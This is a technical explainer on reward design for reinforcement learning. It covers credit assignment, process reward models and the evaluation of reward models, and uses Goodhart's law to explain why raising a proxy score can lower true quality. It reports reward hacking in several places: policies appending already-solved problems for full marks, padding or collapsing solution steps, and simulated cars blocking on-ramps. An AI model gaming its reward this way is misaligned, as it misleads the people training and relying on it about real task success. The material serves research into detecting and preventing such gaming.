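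Cho and Tran report that IRPO beat hierarchical skills, a successor to random network distillation and other methods on grid mazes and continuous control tasks. It reached the best possible result in the mazes and came close in the continuous control tasks. IRPO still needs at least one copy of the policy to find the task reward, because otherwise there is nothing to work backwards from. Adding exploration rewards makes this more likely, but each one needs its own copy, which must be trained separately.

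### Dividing the final reward among the steps

Once some attempts succeed, the difficulty is finding out which steps led to success. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict an attempt's final reward from the steps so far, then rewards each step by the change in that prediction. The following example shows how this might work for the kitchen robot.

| What the robot has just done | Predicted final reward | Reward for the step |
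|---|---|---|
| Started | 0.10 | – |
| Filled the sink | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Washed the dishes | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Walked round the table | 0.60 | 0 |
| Stacked plates at the edge of the worktop | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Put everything away | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The rewards add up to 0.90, which is the real reward of 1 minus the network's prediction at the start. If the network's last prediction is wrong, a correction at the end makes up the difference. Each attempt's total therefore differs from its real return only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. This method resembles potential-based shaping, except that the step rewards replace the final reward instead of adding to it. Bahrpeyma stresses that such methods need their own proof and that the one by Ng and colleagues does not cover them.

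The same idea works for a learned score. In *Dense Reward for Free* (2024), Chan and colleagues split a reward model's single score for a response among its tokens. But no method of this kind can help a policy that never succeeds. If every attempt in the data earned zero, the network predicts zero at every step, so no step is rewarded.

### Process reward models

For language models, the usual approach is to score the steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to 12,000 maths problems. Out of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the one a process model scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model. OpenAI used these scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy.

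Human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced them by having a language model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reached the right answer, but this requires a known answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement by having a language model check each solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on each step. On 75 solutions that the researchers marked by hand, the majority verdict matched theirs on 89% of steps, against 76% for a single check. A scorer trained on the majority verdicts was slightly better at finding the first wrong step than one trained on labels from a checker that was given the answers. Rahman and colleagues found that giving the checker the answer biased it towards passing bad steps when the final answer was right and failing good steps when the final answer was wrong.

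They then used these scorers to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 17,000 problems with GRPO.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 43.9% |
| Scorer that marks each step, then gives a verdict | 44.1% |
| Scorer that explains each mark, then gives a verdict | 47.4% |

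Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the best learned scorer still beat the known answers by 3.7 points when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem. This may be because an answer check gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, whereas a scorer that evaluates the steps can give that solution a low score.

However, the policy in these runs received a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole solution, based on the final verdict, and no scores for individual steps. The result is good evidence for scorers that check each step before they decide, but not for dividing the reward among steps. The evidence for dividing the reward is a smaller comparison on three benchmarks, where Rahman and colleagues raised accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0% by withholding credit from wrong steps in successful solutions and blame from correct steps in failed ones.

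### Step scores without step labels

PRIME (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gets a score for every token without judging any steps. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π_opt = π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. Rearranging gives

r = β log(π_opt/π₀) + β log Z,

so the ratio between two language models can serve as a score. Cui and colleagues train one model so that this ratio is high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. As in the policy gradient, the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so each token has its own score, β log(π(token)/π₀(token)). If training doubles a token's probability and β is 1, the token earns 0.69.

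This requires only labels for whether final answers are right, so the engineers can keep updating the scorer on the policy's latest attempts. PRIME needed 40% as many steps as training with outcome rewards alone to reach the same training reward. Its average on the six benchmarks, 43.6%, is almost the same as Rahman and colleagues' result with known answers, but the two projects trained their models differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which reward is better.

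### How policies farm step scores

Rahman and colleagues found three ways a policy raised its reward without solving more problems. The way it did so depended on how they converted the scores into a reward.

When the reward was the scorer's final verdict and there were no rules on format, the policy attempted the problem, then added a different, already solved problem. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks. With both step-marking scorers, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A scorer trained to give only a verdict collapsed in the same way at about step 400. The fix was to give a reward only when the solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

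The next reward was 0.6 if the scorer accepted the answer, plus 0.4 times the share of steps it marked correct. The policy learned to pad its solutions by spreading simple additions over several lines, and a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If the scorer accepts the answer but marks one step wrong, the reward is 0.979 with 19 steps and 0.990 with 39. GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so this small difference gives the padded solution a large push if the other 15 solutions all score 0.979.

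The policy also padded its solutions when Rahman and colleagues withheld misplaced credit and blame but did not penalise extra steps. Their scorer missed more errors in long solutions, so longer solutions had fewer steps marked wrong.

A third formula, which came from an earlier project called Tango, had the opposite effect. It gives each of a solution's K steps a reward of 1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, subtracts the average step reward μ across all solutions, and adds up what remains from each step to the end. If every step is correct, the total at the first step is in proportion to

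K × (1/K − μ) = 1 − Kμ.

With μ = 0.1, ten correct steps earn nothing and a single step earns 0.9. The policy duly wrote whole solutions as one step.

Padding and collapsing steps raise the same problem as the bicycle riding in circles, because the total reward depends on how the policy divides up its work, when it should depend only on how much progress the policy has made. Rewarding the change in a prediction, as RUDDER does, avoids this because splitting a step in two also splits its reward. The reward can still be wrong if the prediction is wrong.

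### Step scores for agents

Agents that operate phones or call tools need many actions to finish a task, so they seem to have the most to gain. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to compare each action on a phone screen with an expert's recorded action. It divides credit among the steps before the first mistake and applies a penalty that grows with the number of mistakes. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from accumulating reward by prolonging an attempt. The step rewards must add up to a target for the whole attempt, based on average step quality, progress relative to the expert and success.

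SOLAR-RL had mixed results. On the harder tasks of a benchmark with recorded screens, it got 69.3% of steps right, against 68.6% for UI-Venus-Navi, an agent trained on almost four times as many steps. But on AndroidWorld, which tests whole tasks in working apps, it completed 33.7% of tasks, against 49.1% for UI-Venus-Navi. This may be partly because comparing the agent with one expert counts a sensible alternative route as a mistake.

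In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer for attempts that use a search engine and a code interpreter. They had a language model repair poor attempts, then trained the scorer to prefer each repaired version to the original. They added its score to the rewards for a correct answer and correct format, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards. But their measure of a good attempt gives no credit for confidence if the text contains words such as "maybe" or "recheck". A scorer trained on these pairs could train a policy to sound confident and stop checking its work.

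### Why DeepSeek avoided learned scores

DeepSeek used automatic checks of answers, code and format to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025. It listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers wrote that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and that their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. They also expected any learned scorer to lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and said that retraining the scorer to prevent this would take more computing power and complicate the process. They did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking.

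Later work has answered some of these objections. PRIME doesn't require steps to be defined or labelled, and it updates its scorer during training with little compute. *ScalePRM* shows that automatic labels can be good enough to beat answer checks, at least in mathematics.

The objection about reward hacking has held up better. Rahman and colleagues' policies learned to hack the reward for full marks within 100 training steps, and the researchers needed hand-written format rules to stop them. Their scorer also missed errors in the longer solutions, even though all solutions were at most 2,048 tokens long, while R1's reasoning can run to tens of thousands.

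DeepSeek went back to learned scorers for judging mathematical proofs, because a proof can reach the right conclusion by invalid steps, which a check of the final answer would miss. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the company trained one language model to grade whole proofs and rewarded another for writing proofs that got high grades. A third model checked whether the errors the grader reported were real. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

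## Does a more accurate scorer train a better policy?

Engineers choosing between scorers usually pick the most accurate one. A scorer's accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people judged better. Random guessing would get 50%. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench, which appeared in 2024, rank reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and responses. This takes far less computing power than training a policy with each scorer and comparing the results.

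However, the responses in a fixed test set usually come from people or other models, while in training the scorer marks only what the policy produces. A scorer for the kitchen robot might easily tell a clean kitchen from a filthy one but do no better than chance at picking the cleaner of two fairly clean kitchens, which may be all a half-trained robot produces. The policy also changes as it learns, so its later responses may be unlike any in the test set. Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher, not on how much higher.

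### Why the gaps between scores matter

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the size of those gaps affects training. It measures their size by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses the policy gives to the same prompt.

Suppose a policy has three equally likely responses to a prompt. A narrow scorer gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and a wide scorer gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the responses correctly, so both are 100% accurate. But the reward variance is 0.000067 with the narrow scorer and 0.167 with the wide one, which is 2,500 times as large. Once we subtract the average score, the best response has an advantage of 0.01 with the narrow scorer and 0.5 with the wide one. The first update in a plain policy gradient is therefore 50 times smaller with the narrow scorer.

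Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on how long training takes:

time ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the time needed to raise either the expected true reward or the expected score by a chosen amount. The constant depends on that amount, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold.

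Earlier work had shown that low reward variance makes the gradient small. That doesn't rule out fast learning, because a small gradient can grow quickly. The new part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the objective stays nearly flat for a long time.

The real delay can be longer than this lower bound. In the example, the bound is 13.6 times higher for the narrow scorer than for the wide one. But if the policy has a separate parameter for each response and there is no KL penalty, the narrow scorer's gradient is always a fiftieth of the wide scorer's, so learning takes 50 times as long.

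A perfectly accurate scorer can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can train it quickly. In the proof, the accurate scorer gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one gives a very high score to a single good response and ranks almost all the others wrongly. Training then quickly makes that good response more probable, provided the policy already produces it occasionally.

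The other consequence is that the best scorer depends on the policy. Suppose one scorer gives a high score only for dishes washed well by hand, and another only for a well-loaded dishwasher. A robot that always goes to the sink can learn from the hand-washing scorer but gets almost no signal from the dishwasher scorer. The reverse is true for a robot that always goes to the dishwasher.

The proofs of both consequences assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each response, which no real language model has. The proofs also don't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best possible one because the method picks the top-scored response however small its lead.

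### Testing the theory on language models

To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold evaluator, a stronger scorer that stands in for the true reward. They trained five scorers on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts that came with the policy's own responses rather than responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth scorer by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

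| Scorer | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold evaluator, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold evaluator | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

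An engineer who tested the learned scorers only on the dataset would choose the one with 76.2% accuracy, which is the worst of them at ranking the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that scorers of this kind were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

The policy was a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with RLOO. This policy-gradient method subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's score, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The squeezed scorer raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. The negative correlation is weak evidence about scorers in general, because the comparison included only a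 handful of them and the researchers had built one to be accurate but improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, training on a learned scorer raised the gold score faster than training on the gold evaluator. With longer training, the gains from learned scorers levelled off sooner and could reverse. More accurate scorers also typically reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting policy. Variance therefore affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy affects whether those changes are useful.

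A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several policies of up to 3 billion parameters. The reward model that produced the highest gold score varied from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but because it was inaccurate, the gold score did not rise correspondingly.

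### Rescaling the scores

The narrow and wide scorers above differ only in scale, so an engineer could fix the narrow one by multiplying its scores by 50. GRPO rescales the scores automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A group with one of each response gets advantages of −1, 0 and 1 from either scorer, which removes the 50-fold delay.

Razin and colleagues had also put their scorers on a common scale before training, but large differences in variance remained. A scorer can have wide gaps between its scores overall and still barely separate the responses that one policy gives to one prompt. In their preliminary tests, multiplying all the scores did not change the trends. They suggest that when the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, which larger scores amplify too.

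GRPO rescales the scores in each group separately, so it widens even those local gaps. This helps if the gaps are correct, as they are by design in the squeezed scorer, but not if they are noise. The theorem doesn't cover this rescaling, but Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO when comparing policies and report that the theory's implications hold for it.

Wang and colleagues treat the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them as separate requirements for a reward. Their method counts wins within a group, which guarantees that different ranks get clearly different scores. A policy trained with this method scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 35.8% when trained with the judge's probabilities.

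### Judges that reason before they answer

Accurate scorers can also train worse policies when training uses no gaps, so small gaps can't be the whole explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs, and its verdicts served as training labels for the smaller judges.

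At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies by online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt and the judge picks one. The update makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, regardless of how strongly the judge preferred it.

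Policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. The ratings are based on the gold evaluator's comparisons. The average difference in peak rating was 126 points, and in five settings the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

In a separate set of ratings, where the policy and judges had 4 billion parameters each, the policy's gold rating peaked at 961 when it was trained with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. At those peaks, the gold evaluator would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 71% of the time. Between steps 320 and 460, the gold rating of the policy trained with the reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501, while its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The gold rating fluctuated, but at step 450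 it was also far below its peak, at 577. Across all eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

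These results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the judges also differed in how they were trained. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by GRPO. The gold evaluator is also an answer-only model from the same family, Qwen3, and may share the answer-only judges' mistakes. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, about half. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, and an evaluator that compares only two stories at a time can't detect that kind of repetition.

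### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

One possible explanation is that training a judge on verdicts alone rewards any reasoning that ends in the right answer. Raychev and colleagues raised this hypothesis but did not test it. The best evidence for it comes from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, somebody writes that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of being kind.

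Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average result on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On one of the benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

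Across all the judges used to train policies, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy, depending on the benchmark. The share of its verdicts that were correct for a sound reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Training Qwen3-14B as a judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the judge was instead rewarded only if both verdict and reason were right, the resulting policy averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

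The correlations come from only a few judges, and a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. The better policy's benchmark results are stronger evidence, because they include mathematics and coding problems whose answers don't depend on Gemini.

### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

A scorer's accuracy predicts the gain from best-of-n sampling better than the gain from training a policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. The rank correlation between a scorer's accuracy and the gain in gold score was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Scorers with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

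Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder by asking scorers to find the one correct response among four. Scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they had started from a different language model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Their result fits the theorem's second consequence, that the best scorer depends on the policy.

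The most direct evidence on human preferences comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). They used nine leading reward models to train copies of one language model by DPO, then collected 12,190 blind votes from people comparing the results. Four of the nine copies were no better than the original. Among these reward models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with a worse policy, but accuracy on a large set of ordinary users' preferences predicted the votes well (correlation 0.77). The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any category in which its scorer is weak.

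A benchmark's value depends heavily on which pairs it contains. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a mathematics test. For each of 14 reward models, they measured how far the model's score diverged from real accuracy as the model picked from up to 1,024 solutions. The table gives r² for one policy, which is the share of the variation in that divergence that each test explained.

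| Correct solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | The same | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 |

The top row shows the design RewardBench uses for mathematics. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones averaged 407, so a scorer could do well on that test by preferring shorter solutions, without checking any mathematics.

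Newer benchmarks are increasingly checked against trained policies. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

### What a test of a scorer should measure

A good test should use the prompts that the policy will train on and several responses to each, including some from the policy itself. The evidence for including the policy's own responses is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that taking all the test responses from the policy did not consistently improve predictions, and that the quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good response with a middling one, probably because the policy soon stops producing bad ones during training.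 But their ten scorers differed only in how many wrong labels they had been trained on. Razin and colleagues varied how accurate their scorers were on the policy's own responses, and found that testing on those responses made a large difference.

The test should also measure the gaps between scores, but wide gaps are only useful between responses that differ in quality. One part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues checks this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer does well if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A scorer that gave "red" a much higher score than "green" would have high reward variance, but would teach the policy to say "red" even though both answers are right.

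No single measure should become the target, though. Kim and colleagues found that one test had an r² of nearly 0.9 with their measure of overoptimisation but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another test reached more than 0.83 with PPO results. Their measure also takes a lot of computation, with over 500,000 scorer calls for one reward model.

The most reliable way to check a scorer is to train the actual policy with it in a trial run and have a gold evaluator or people assess the policy's responses at intervals. The trial has to last about as long as the real training. In the comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a trial that stopped at step 320 would have ended at the reasoning judge's best result and missed the 300-point fall that followed.

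## Why can raising a score lower the quality it stands for?

In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing runs, the judge's rating of the policy's stories kept rising while the gold evaluator's rating fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

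*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together. In the regressional kind, a score is quality plus some error, so picking high scores also favours errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average.

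In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where score and quality were correlated. If plates came out cleaner when the kitchen robot used two spoonfuls of detergent instead of one, a scorer may learn to reward using more detergent, and the robot may then use the whole bottle.

The causal kind arises when a feature is correlated with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scorer may learn to reward length, even though padding an answer adds no information.

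In the adversarial kind, the policy manipulates the score, like a robot holding a picture of a tidy kitchen up to the camera. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its experiments because the models were not powerful enough.

Regressional error with bell curves like these only makes the gains smaller than they look. Something else has to happen for quality to fall.

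### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why quality falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, so it is a linear function of the point. The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and its corners are policies that never act at random.

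Suppose all that matters in the kitchen is how many racks of dishes the robot puts away in an evening, *x*, and how many it washes, *y*. The robot can do nothing, which puts it at O(0, 0). It can wash two racks and put them away, at P(2, 2), or skip the washing and have time to put away three, at Q(3, 0). By mixing these behaviours, it can reach any point in the triangle OPQ. A scorer that works from a photograph responds mostly to clear worktops, so the proxy reward is 3x + y. The household cares more about washing, so its true reward is x + 2y. The vectors of reward coefficients, (3, 1) and (1, 2), are 45 degrees apart.

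| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| O: does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Where the climb meets edge PQ, at (2.57, 0.86) | 8.57 | 4.29 |
| Q: puts away three dirty racks | 9 | 3 |
| P: washes two racks and puts them away | 8 | 6 |

From O, the proxy reward rises fastest if the robot puts away three racks for every one it washes. Both rewards rise until the robot reaches the edge PQ, where it runs out of time. It must then wash two fewer racks to put away one more, which adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the proxy reward but changes the true reward by 1 − 4 = −3. The robot moves along the edge to Q without ever reaching P, the best policy for the household. The last 5% gain in proxy reward lowers the true reward by 30%.

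Hitting a boundary doesn't always lower the true reward. If a household's true reward were 2x − y, it would also be 45 degrees from the proxy and equal 4.29 at the edge, but it would then rise to 6 at Q. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can start to fall at a boundary only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. Here the second angle is only 8 degrees. It shrinks as optimisation continues, so in a polytope with many sides, later turns are riskier than early ones.

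Real training algorithms follow the steepest path only roughly, but the true reward can fall on other paths too. Suppose the robot starts by choosing O, P and Q a third of the time each, and engineers gradually weaken a KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under that penalty gives a true reward that rises from 3 to 4.14 and then drops back towards 3.

### How common is the drop?

Karwowski and colleagues generated trees, grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions. One was the true reward, and ten blends of the two were proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. They then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell.

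This shows that the drop can happen without a setup designed to cause it. But 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real training runs go wrong, because it depends on the mix of random proxies, which engineers would not choose, and counts any drop, however small. The environments were also tiny, and the algorithm had a complete model of each, so it could find exploits that a robot learning by trial and error might miss. The other 80.7% were not all successes either, because a proxy can lead to a poor policy without quality first rising and then falling.

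### Scores for whole trajectories

The polytope of visit frequencies applies only if the reward is a sum over steps, and many learned scores are not. Suppose a scorer penalises half-finished jobs by giving a robot 1 for an evening in which it washes all the plates or none, and 0 otherwise. One robot washes half the plates every evening, alternating halves, and another washes all of them every second evening. Both wash each plate equally often, but the first always scores 0 and the second always scores 1. Visit frequencies can't capture this difference unless the state records what the robot has already done.

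Describing a policy by the probability of each whole trajectory solves this. The expected score is then Σ p(τ) r(τ), which is linear in those probabilities for any scorer. For a language model with one prompt, each coordinate is the probability of one response, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. The argument about boundaries still holds, but there are far too many dimensions to calculate the angles. The argument also assumes a fixed scorer, because retraining the scorer during the run changes the uphill direction.

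### When can a proxy not be hacked?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward, hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If a policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2).

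The attic-and-bedroom proxy is also hackable if the robot can behave randomly. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets a higher proxy reward than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten (1 against 0.9), but a lower true reward (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If policies can vary their action probabilities freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other. In the triangle, putting away one more rack and washing one fewer adds 2 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward, and a small step that way is possible from any policy inside the triangle. Considering only policies close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because even a small region has room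 for such a step.

The theorem may not strictly apply to a neural network, which usually has too few parameters to produce every possible policy. But the network would avoid the problem only if this limit ruled out exactly the policies that exploit the proxy, and there is no reason to expect that.

The more serious weakness is the definition, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find them. The definition is also symmetric, so a dishwashing reward would count as hackable if some policy solved climate change and left the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", but conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Practically every proxy in the survey by Karwowski and colleagues was hackable in this sense,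 and optimising most of them produced no drop in true reward.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers worry about. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. They checked the definition on five tasks. The last two columns below give the true reward, which for the trained policies is the median of five runs.

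| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic response | Omits the political cost of decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | Uses a small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
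| Watering tomatoes | Counts every plant as watered if the robot stands in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic task, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramp so that the cars already on the motorway could go faster. The correlation between score and quality had held for ordinary driving, where cars rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely.

These five tasks show that the definition fits known cases, but three of them came from an earlier study of reward hacking, so they don't show how often correlated proxies fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has since used the same definition to prove a guarantee for its method.

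The definition depends heavily on the reference policy. If the kitchen robot spends a third of its evenings on each of O, P and Q, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.81. If it never idles and splits its evenings between P and Q, the correlation is −1. Nearly all the agreement came from evenings when the robot did nothing. A reward can therefore stop being a proxy once the policy has learned the easy part of the task.

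The definition also excludes any loss that leaves the policy above its starting point. If a robot's true reward rises from 0 to 4.29 and then falls to 3, the fall does not count as reward hacking. Engineers would still want to know that the robot had done better earlier.

### Rare but enormous errors

The size of a scorer's rarest errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how quickly very large gaps become less likely as their size grows.

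In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. Scores are heavy-tailed if the probability that a score exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. They proved that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

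In the proof, the probability of a score above *t* rises to c/*t*, for some constant c. With c = 10, this adds at least about 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly 10/*t* times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. The table compares a heavy tail, where the original probability is 1/*t*³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−*t*).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
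|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.68 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference policy in 99,999 of 100,000 responses and scores above a million in the other. If that score is all error, the policy is no better than the reference policy, and the change barely increases the KL penalty.

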